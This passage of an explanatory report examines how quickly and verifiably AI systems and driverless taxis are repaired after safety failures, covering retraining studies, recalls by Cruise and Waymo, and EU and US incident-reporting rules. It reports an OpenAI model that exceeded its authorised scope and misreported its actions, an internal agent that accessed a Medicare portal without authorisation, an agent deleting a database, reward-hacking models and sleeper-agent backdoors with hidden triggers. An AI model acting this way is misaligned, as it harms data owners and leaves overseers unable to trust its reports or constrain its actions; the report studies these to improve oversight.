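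The danger is therefore probably small for a developer who retrains all the weights of a model. It is harder to dismiss for companies that customise someone else's model with methods that need little computation. Cloud and colleagues reliably produced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's customisation service, and OpenAI has not disclosed how that service trains its models. The evidence concerns favourite animals, trees and bands, and a harmful tendency might spread more or less easily.

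A fault can also return because the repair did not change the model. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in July 2026, unwanted behaviour by some of OpenAI's internal research models returned within days of a repair to the infrastructure around them.

### Replacement in place of repair

A developer that doubts it can repair a model may decide not to use the model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

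*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. Inaccurate reports make the scope problem harder to repair, because engineers who retrain an agent to stay in scope rely partly on its reports to check whether the retraining worked.

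Training also has to keep a model within its scope without making it lazy, so that it still pursues a task when it meets an obstacle, according to a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). A model that gives up at the first obstacle will never exceed its authority, but it will not be very useful. The specified condition for such a repair therefore has to include a minimum of useful work as well as a limit on misbehaviour.

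The decision was easier than it would have been for a deployed system. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and nobody was using GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI could investigate without a time limit. The main drawback was a delayed product. If OpenAI had found the same faults a month after launch, it would have had to choose between retraining the model under pressure and moving customers back to GPT-6 Astra.

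A replacement model may also reuse part of the old one. Davis (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that OpenAI would investigate the failures and use the same base model for further research. A base model is the result of the first and longest stage of training, before a company shapes it into a product. A new model built on that base could be free of the deception if it came from the later stages, but would start with the same fault if it came from the base.

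### Which faults retrain out, and how anyone would know

The hopeful results come from faults that researchers had recently added and could trigger at will, such as emergent misalignment. A few hundred good examples, preferably on the same subject as the bad ones, removed nearly all of it. The faults that persisted either depended on a cue missing from the repair data, as in *Sleeper Agents* and Anthropic's study, or were still being rewarded, as in Google's training run. A company that discovers a fault in its product may not know which kind it is.

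Records of its training data can help a developer choose what to test. Dubiński and colleagues knew which cue to try because they knew that the bad examples were about code. A developer could likewise write test questions in the style of any batch it suspects and put them to the retrained model. This takes little work and would have exposed every fault in the table above, but it doesn't help if the developer can't tell which data caused the fault.

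The model's internal activity is another source of evidence. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored zero on the main misalignment test. A developer could therefore check this feature after retraining. They could also use it to look for the checkpoint where a fault began, because a behavioural test would put the start too late. However, Wang and colleagues called theirs a relatively straightforward case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and could compare the model with a clean version from shortly before.

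Searching for an unknown trigger is harder, but there has been some progress. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on a public copy of a sleeper agent, which repeats a hateful phrase whenever a prompt starts with a particular marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most likely triggers, although none of them set off the behaviour. An engineer would learn roughly where to look but would still have to find the marker itself, because retraining on the near misses alone could repeat the mistake of adversarial training.

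Some researchers try to remove the fault directly from the model's internal workings. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that penalties on the internal signs of a bad trait tend to fail because the model learns another way to represent the trait during further training, in one case by the second pass through the data. The paper's method blocks the relevant directions completely, and the trait did not return on a second pass. This is encouraging, but two passes through a small dataset are a short trial compared with the updates a commercial model receives over a year.

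It would also help developers to know why a fault had developed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If such measurements prove reliable, a developer could remove the pressure that rewards cheating before retraining the model, and would rely less on the model's good behaviour as evidence that retraining had worked.

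These checks apply only to the weights the developer tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that when a model keeps learning after release, its evaluation results describe the model as it was before the update. A developer that retrains its model every month would also have to retest an old repair every month, including with the cues that once brought the fault back.

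## Driverless cars withdrawn from service: Cruise and Waymo

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when their repaired systems were ready for the public. But a company that runs driverless taxis in California needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can suspend or restrict those permits after a safety failure. The service may therefore return long after engineers finish the repair, or not at all.

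### Cruise: a remedy within weeks, but no return

On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is often the safest response to a crash, but here the car dragged her about 20 feet, which caused much of the harm. She survived with serious injuries.

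The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October. Cruise's cars had kept driving with the same fault for the 22 days before the suspension. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the video Cruise first showed officials ended before the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to show the full video but had connection problems, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide on 26 October.

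On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The new version kept a car still after this kind of collision, and Cruise said it would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise had already installed it in test cars with human drivers aboard, and promised to install it in the rest before they drove without a human driver again. Cruise therefore had a software fix within 36 days of the failure.

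Cruise could not have verified this remedy by driving. It estimated that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such collisions occur at random, Cruise would have had to drive about 30 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that the new rate was below one in 10 million miles, and about 300 million miles to show that it was below one in 100 million. Waymo, the Google sister company that now runs the largest US robotaxi service, had driven just over 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. Engineers can instead recreate the collision in simulation, but that tests only the crashes they think to simulate.

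Cruise partially resumed operations in April 2024, when it sent cars back to Phoenix with people driving them. In May it let the software drive under human supervision. It later did the same in Dallas and Houston, but it never again carried paying passengers without a driver. On 10 December 2024, 435 days after the collision, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. A later analysis for the California State Assembly lists Cruise as having lost both permits.

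Cruise would pass a 60-day limit if the software remedy counted as restoration, but it would fail any limit if restoration meant driverless service. The DMV's part in that failure can't be determined, because GM gave up before the DMV had decided whether to let Cruise back. Cruise's crash reporting was a problem as well as its software. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false one. The DMV would have had to judge the repair largely on evidence from Cruise, and a software update gave it no reason to trust that evidence.

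### Waymo: three attempts to keep cars out of closed lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the first failures. On 11 April, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and handled closures.

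This first repair did not prevent the next failure, on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day, and SFist (2026) reported that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

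The second repair was a software update. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 affected cars had it. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

According to Waymo's recall report, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that public rides returned only in late July, so the June date may refer to driving without public passengers. The return included areas with construction, according to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo.

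*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the failures then came back, with at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software again to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, before that update. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, so it was probably the incident of 9 November. If so, the third repair failed within three days.

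It is harder to tell whether the June software helped at all. Waymo's report describes 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and there were 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and had a larger fleet by the autumn, so the rate per closed lane encountered could have fallen a lot. Waymo has not published the figures needed to calculate it.

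The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, citing the Burlingame entries and another car's attempt to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. It called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

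On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had corrected that software before it filed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways for now. The repair time for the freeway fault is censored, because the record ends before Waymo completed the repair.

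| Failure | Containment | Software remedy | Full service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2 October 2023 | 22 days in California, 24 days nationwide | At most 36 days | Never restored |
| Waymo, 18 May 2026 | 1 day | 42 days, for the whole fleet | About 10 weeks, until the first public freeway rides |
| Waymo, from October 2026 | Up to 41 days in California | None by 30 November, after up to 60 days | Not restored by 30 November |

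The last two rows could also describe the same failure. If the June software never removed the fault, repair time should be counted from the first Phoenix entry on 11 April, and by 30 November the repair had been unfinished for 233 days.

### Safe on city streets, still failed on freeways

Waymo's taxis kept running on city streets throughout the November ban, and gave more than half a million rides a week. This is restoration to reduced service, in which the operator gives up the part of the task that the system cannot do safely and continues with the rest. A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. Waymo removed freeways from this domain but did not repair the cars' ability to drive on them.

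Whether that counts as restored depends on the specified condition. If the condition is that cars no longer enter closed freeway lanes, Waymo met it as soon as the last car left the freeway, but by the end of November it had not restored the service that customers had in October. Under the first condition, a company could achieve an excellent maintainability figure by removing each function that fails, so the figure should always come with a list of what the system can no longer do.

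Reduced service is safe only if the fault cannot occur where the cars still operate. This was true for only one of the two November recalls. Keeping cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but police also direct traffic by hand at ordinary intersections, so Waymo had to correct the second fault in the software. Avoiding freeways also adds some risk, because trips usually take longer and pass more intersections and pedestrians. The restriction probably still improves safety when the alternative is driving at speed towards construction workers, but nobody has published a comparison.

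The operator also has to be able to keep the system inside the boundary. This is harder with floods than with freeway entrances, because floods have no fixed place on a map. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a fault that made Waymo's cars slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April. A month later, SFist reported, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, so the interim limits had evidently been too loose.

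Under new California rules described by Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. Officials who know about a fire or a burst water main can therefore keep the cars away without waiting for Waymo to recognise the danger.

### What counts as a remedy in a recall

A US vehicle recall requires the manufacturer to remedy a safety defect free of charge, by repairing the vehicle, replacing it or refunding the owner. It does not necessarily take the car off the road. Waymo owns all its taxis, so it could install the June software itself and had no other owners to notify.

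The manufacturer proposes a remedy to NHTSA and describes the defect and the schedule for correcting it. NHTSA does not have to approve the remedy in advance, but it can investigate whether the remedy is adequate. It also distinguishes permanent remedies from temporary ones. In a letter about the flood recall, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the permanent remedy in an amended report, even though every affected car already had the interim update.

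A recall can be complete before anyone has verified that it worked. Completion is usually measured by the share of vehicles that have received the remedy, and by that measure Waymo's recall was 100% complete on 29 June. Waymo's amended recall report of 2 July describes what the new software changed and when each stage of installation took place, but gives no test results and no rate of lane entries before or after the update.

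In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but set off again while the buses' red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted that December, records that all affected cars had the updated software. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The two accounts could both be true, because Waymo was comparing its cars with people, who also pass school buses illegally, while the district wanted the cars to stop doing it and asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

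### Returning by permission

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), a local news report, lists the conditions for resuming freeway service. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain. The DMV will then review the corrective measures and decide whether service can resume. These conditions are broader than the closed-lane defect, so Waymo could install an update that corrects the defect and still not be allowed back on freeways.

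The DMV has announced no pass mark, such as a maximum number of entries per thousand closures, and no date for a decision. This lets it consider evidence it didn't anticipate, which is sensible when the last two repairs failed. But nobody can calculate the probability that Waymo will meet the condition until the DMV makes it precise. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence at lower risk.

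Waiting for a decision resembles what ITU called administrative delay, and it can be long. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which separately authorises companies to charge passengers for driverless rides, approved a Waymo filing on 14 August 2026, 198 days after Waymo submitted it on 28 January. Waymo had added to the filing in May, however (CPUC, 2026). The filing also predates the freeway failures, so its approval time is only a rough guide to how long a review after a repair would take.

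The wait may be worthwhile if it prevents a premature return to service. Waymo appears to have made the July decision to return itself, and its cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. A demanding review might or might not have found the remaining fault. The DMV has no authority outside California, so Waymo can end its voluntary November pause there when it chooses.

### What carries over to chatbots and agents

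Reduced service is the practice from driverless cars that transfers best to AI agents. An operator can withdraw an agent's permission to delete databases while still letting it draft emails, and software outside the model can enforce the limit. Replit's separation of test and live databases worked similarly.

Removing one subject from a chatbot is harder than withdrawing driverless cars from service. A company that blocks questions about medicines needs a filter that recognises them, but users can ask about "the white tablets my mother left" or have a fictional nurse ask the question. If the filter misses such questions, the chatbot still answers questions on a subject its operator believes is blocked.

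Driverless cars also produce unusually good evidence of failure. Police officers and construction workers may see a car enter a coned-off lane, and it is usually clear whether it has done so. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven and could in principle count the closures they met. A chatbot company can count conversations, but it may not know how many could have triggered the fault, or whether a satisfied user received dangerous advice.

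Even for cars, a crash rate over all miles driven can hide a particular fault. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, Potter reports. That is a good reason to want them on the road, but weak evidence about how they handle closed lanes, which make up a tiny part of the miles behind the figure. Similarly, a chatbot's average score on a broad safety test is weak evidence that engineers have repaired one particular fault.

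A company that runs a model on its own servers can, like Waymo, update every copy and know which version is in use. If other people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot withdraw their copies of a faulty model or make them install a fix.

Most chatbots have no regulator equivalent to the DMV. Governments can block a chatbot after a failure, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok, but a block does not by itself establish what the operator must prove to have it lifted. The DMV can list construction zones and emergency vehicles because driving is a bounded task with rules that existed before the software. A regulator could write a similar list for an agent that only processes refunds, but for a general chatbot it would first have to decide which of the millions of things people ask about to include.

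## Time limits and repair duties in law and company practice

A telephone company's repair deadline usually comes from a contract or a regulator, and its technicians follow a maintenance manual. Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for AI systems, but most of these deadlines are for reporting a failure rather than repairing it. AI companies largely write their own repair procedures.

### What EU law requires after a failure

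Under the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 20*), a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. High-risk systems include those that employers use in hiring and lenders use to assess credit. A provider can comply by switching the system off, and there is no time limit for restoring it.

The duty in Article 20 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. Under the amendment, Article 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A provider with an old system may therefore prefer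 a small patch to a redesign that would fix the fault more thoroughly.

Reporting has firmer time limits than repair. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action "without delay", again with no fixed deadline.

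Article 73's reporting duty seems to be in force, but it clearly applies to few systems, if any. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains the article, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

Article 73 also requires providers to inform the authorities before they look for the cause by altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis. xAI found the cause of Grok's July 2025 failure by removing instructions and watching what changed, and the rule would cover this kind of investigation in a high-risk system. The rule is reasonable because a hasty repair can destroy evidence. It need not slow the repair much, since the provider doesn't have to wait for permission and could experiment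 on a copy.

The European Commission's *Article 79* comes closest to setting a repair deadline. If a national authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the Act, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Three weeks is plenty of time to change a prompt, but Waymo needed 42 days from the May 2026 failure to get new software into all its cars. The operator can also comply by withdrawing the system instead of repairing it. The period starts only after the authority has completed its evaluation, so it excludes the time taken to discover and investigate the failure.

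The amendment gives similar powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models and some of the systems built on them. The office can order an operator to comply within "a reasonable period" and, if the operator does not, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The operator must then describe the measures it took, but this description does not verify that the system has been restored.

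One new rule comes closer to defining what a repair must achieve. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. A year earlier, xAI responded to the same kind of failure in Grok by limiting image generation to paying users, a measure that would be hard to defend under this test. But lawmakers did not specify an acceptable failure rate or how soon a provider must correct its safeguards.

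### Reporting deadlines for the largest models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on general-purpose models, for which the EU has separate rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code.

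The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company to send its first incident report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

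There is no deadline for resolving an incident. An incident is "resolved" once the company has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. By this definition, OpenAI could probably have called the April 2025 sycophancy incident resolved when it finished rolling back GPT-4o, although it had no sycophancy test to check the result.

The reports could still become the best available record of repair times. They must include each incident's start and end dates, or the best approximations, any related near misses, and the company's analysis of the cause. But the reports go to regulators, not to the public. Companies may also combine similar incidents in one report, so a fault that recurred twice within a few days might look like a single failure.

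The California law SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), developers of the most compute-intensive models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

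"Critical safety incident" here covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control, but only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which is defined by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The GPT-4o and Grok failures of 2025 would probably not have qualified. The state's form has fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It has no field for when the failure ended, so nobody could calculate a repair time from the form alone.

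CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. Companies may redact trade secrets from the versions that legislators receive. The state will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

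| Rule | Time limit | Clock starts | What the company must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | "Immediately" | When the provider has reason to suspect a breach of the Act | Correct or stop | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | When the company becomes aware of the incident | Report | August 2026, but the high-risk categories come later |
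| EU AI Act, Article 79 | At most 15 working days | After the authority's finding | Correct or stop | August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | When the company learns of its model's involvement | Report | August 2025, enforceable a year later |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Discovery | Report | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the company determines that an incident occurred | Report | January 2027 |

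### A breach that took 83 days to report

No reporting period in the table starts before the company notices the failure. An incident in Australia shows how much time this can leave out.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email about 36 hours later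 and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

OpenAI therefore took about 54 days to discover the failure and another 29 to report it, or 83 in total. A 15-day limit counted from discovery would have excluded the first 54 days and made the report due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI submitted it. Even SB 53 might not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the government found no sign that the agent had reached personal information.

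An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), gives the starting date, when the access occurred, as 18 July. This is probably a mistake for 18 June, which was still the date in the United States at the time of the access.

OpenAI said it had waited to share its findings with the government because it wanted to investigate and give a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Article 73 allows for this problem by letting a provider submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

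The delay mattered because two systems needed repair and OpenAI controlled only one of them. OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments its agents used, but Services Australia was responsible for the portal and could not start fixing a vulnerability it did not know about. The government later closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. This took the agency at most two weeks from the start of repair but at least 83 days from the failure, and for most of that longer period anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

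OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If so, staff might learn of a similar failure today within hours, which would reduce the delay in discovery far more than any of these reporting deadlines could.

### Restoration deadlines in finance and telephony

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires each firm to set a recovery time objective for each of its functions, which is the longest the function should be out of service after a disruption. The firm also sets a recovery point objective, which is the most data it can accept losing, measured in time. If the recovery point objective is one hour, the firm needs a usable copy of its data no more than an hour old.

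The firm usually chooses its own recovery limits, taking into account how important the function is, and supervisors can examine its choices. But EU rules require central counterparties, which guarantee trades between other firms, to recover their critical functions within two hours. DORA also requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to check that recovered data are intact.

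A recovery time objective is a target with no stated probability of meeting it, so it is not a maintainability figure. British telephone regulation has come closer. In 2018 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, required that by 2020–21 Openreach, which maintains most of the country's telephone lines, complete 88% of fault repairs within one or two working days of being told of the fault. The limit depended on the service level the telephone company had bought. For customers on the two-day service, this meant that M(2 working days) had to be at least 0.88.

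Openreach repairs enough lines for Ofcom to check such a percentage every year. Financial firms have fewer serious failures, but they can check whether a recovery worked by comparing account balances with transaction records. Some parts of an AI system could meet similar targets. An operator could set a two-hour objective for restoring Claude after an outage, or a recovery point of one hour for an agent's stored memory. An objective for removing sycophancy is much harder to set, because the operator may have no agreed test for whether the fault is gone.

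### Who writes the repair procedure

Maintainability assumes prescribed procedures, and *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was an early proposal of such procedures for AI. It adapts incident response from cybersecurity to the most capable AI models, with responses ranging from limiting particular users or features to shutting a model down. It recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, maintain dedicated response teams, and agree with business customers in advance that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. The advance agreement matters because a hospital that relies on a model may resist losing it at short notice. The proposal doesn't cover models whose weights anyone can download.

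*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is the English version of a German catalogue for assessing AI applications. It calls for operators to be able to roll a system back at any time, but doesn't specify how long the rollback may take. An operator could meet this requirement with a rollback that can start at any time but takes a week to finish.

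SB 53 gives companies' own procedures some legal force. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But each company decides what its framework contains, and the law does not require it to specify a rollback time, hold drills or keep an earlier version ready.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, combined the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other public material to model a typical developer that uses AI coding agents internally. The material was fairly detailed about access controls, monitoring and restrictions on what agents can run, but much vaguer about who can stop them. It named nobody as responsible for pausing, restricting or rerouting a system, or for reporting incidents.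 One role had authority to expand an agent's deployment temporarily before an audit, but no role had matching authority to reduce it.

The companies may well have assigned these jobs privately, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. The missing names still matter for maintainability. If an engineer finds a dangerous fault at 3 a.m. and nobody on duty is authorized to withdraw the model, the hours it takes to find someone who is authorized count as administrative delay. A drill would reveal this problem before a real failure did and give the company a time it could report.

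Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as the point at which a developer can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. The time limit therefore depends on how fast the system can do damage. They question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough, given how quickly agents act. That delay would have been far too long at PocketOS, where an agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

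They also propose that a system which can no longer be rolled back safely must stop until it can. For example, if a supplier withdrew the old version of a tool that an agent's rollback depended on, the operator would have to pause the agent that day, even if it was behaving perfectly. Such pauses would be expensive, and operators would need to rehearse rollback often to know whether it still worked. The rule also could not be applied literally to an agent that sends emails, because sent emails cannot be undone. It seems most useful for the parts of a system that an operator can save and restore, combined with separate limits on irreversible actions.

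### A withdrawal that needed no repair

A model can also leave service without a safety failure. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after US export controls, and their return did not depend on a repair. Customers lost the service, so the interruption counts in a calculation of availability. A record of repair times should leave it out, because the length of the interruption does not show how quickly Anthropic's engineers can find and correct a fault.

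It differs from Waymo's absence from California's freeways, where the regulator wants evidence of a repair before it restores permission. An incident record therefore needs to state why a system was withdrawn and what its return depended on, as well as the dates of withdrawal and return. Otherwise a company could shorten its average restoration time by including short withdrawals that involved no fault, or lengthen it by including a long legal dispute.

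### Whether the law should set a deadline for restoration

The main argument for a fixed deadline is that it makes companies accountable. Words such as "immediately" and "without delay" are hard to enforce because a company can nearly always give reasons for taking longer. Anthropic, for example, took 34 days to reverse its change to Claude Code's reasoning effort. With a limit agreed in advance, a company that left a dangerous fault unfixed for that long would have to explain why. It would also have a reason to prepare by keeping tested earlier versions and authorizing someone on duty to use them.

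The argument against a deadline is that it rewards a company for declaring a system restored, and the final test is the easiest step to shorten. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 1,000 and testers can check 100 answers an hour. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, they need to check about 3,000 answers, which takes 30 hours. If the limit is 24 hours and the repair has taken 12, they can check only 1,200 answers in the remaining 12 hours. A system that still had the fault would pass that test about 30% of the time. If it passed, the company would meet the deadline, but its customers would be using a faulty system that everyone believed was repaired.

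A deadline could also push engineers towards quick repairs that only suppress the symptom, as the misapplied penalty did in Google's training run.

Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different stages. A fixed legal limit makes sense for containment, with exceptions for systems such as medical devices that patients depend on. Outsiders can easily check whether a feature is off, and early containment does little damage even when it is unnecessary, as long as people can manage without the system for a while. Restoration is better suited to the approach in DORA, in which the operator sets its own objective in advance, tests its plan and answers to a supervisor. The supervisor would also have to examine the operator's tests, since an operator that chooses both its time limit and its definition of "restored" can easily meet the limit by weakening the definition.

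## What can count as restored when behaviour is only partly understood

An operator has to define "restored" before anyone can calculate the probability of restoring an AI system in time. At least five definitions are possible: the harm has stopped, an earlier version is running, the system passes tests specific to the incident, the system matches a reference version on a broad set of tests, or engineers have removed the cause and a trial period has passed without a recurrence. Each definition works for only some failures.

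### Five definitions and the cases that defeat them

One option is to count a system as restored once the harm has stopped. This matters most to the people at risk, and outsiders can sometimes check it. The definition suited Grok in July 2025, when xAI disabled a bot that was praising Hitler in public. But an operator can always meet it by switching the system off without repairing anything. Harm can also seem to have stopped because nobody reports it, which is likely when a chatbot flatters people in private.

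Engineers can confirm that an earlier version is running by comparing files, without judging the model's answers. That is enough to count the system as restored when the fault arrived with one update and the rest of the system has stayed the same, but not if the earlier version also had the fault. Anthropic's code from early August 2025, for example, already had the token-selection bug.

One way to check whether a system has been restored is to rerun the inputs that caused the failure, as xAI did when it ran Grok on the posts that had triggered the incident. This test is easy to run, and it is convincing if the fault has a known trigger. However, it misses faults whose triggers nobody recorded. For example, a retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers again when it was asked for Python formatting.

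A broad comparison with a reference version can find damage that the repair caused, or a part of the fault that nobody had complained about, such as the insecure code that OpenAI's model still wrote after retraining on health advice. It misses faults that appear only under settings the testers did not try.

Under the most demanding definition, a system is restored once the cause of the failure has been removed and the failure has not recurred during a waiting period. This worked well for the Google chips that Anthropic misconfigured in 2025, because engineers could correct the setting and watch for stray Thai characters. It fails for Waymo's freeway fault, because the gap between the return of public rides and the next reported lane entries was long enough for Waymo to pass a 60-day trial.

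### One repair record, five probabilities

Suppose a company has had 20 safety failures, and the same staff handled them all under the same procedures. The invented figures below show the share of failures after which the system counted as restored within each time limit, measured from the failure.

| Definition of restored | Within 24 hours | Within 7 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
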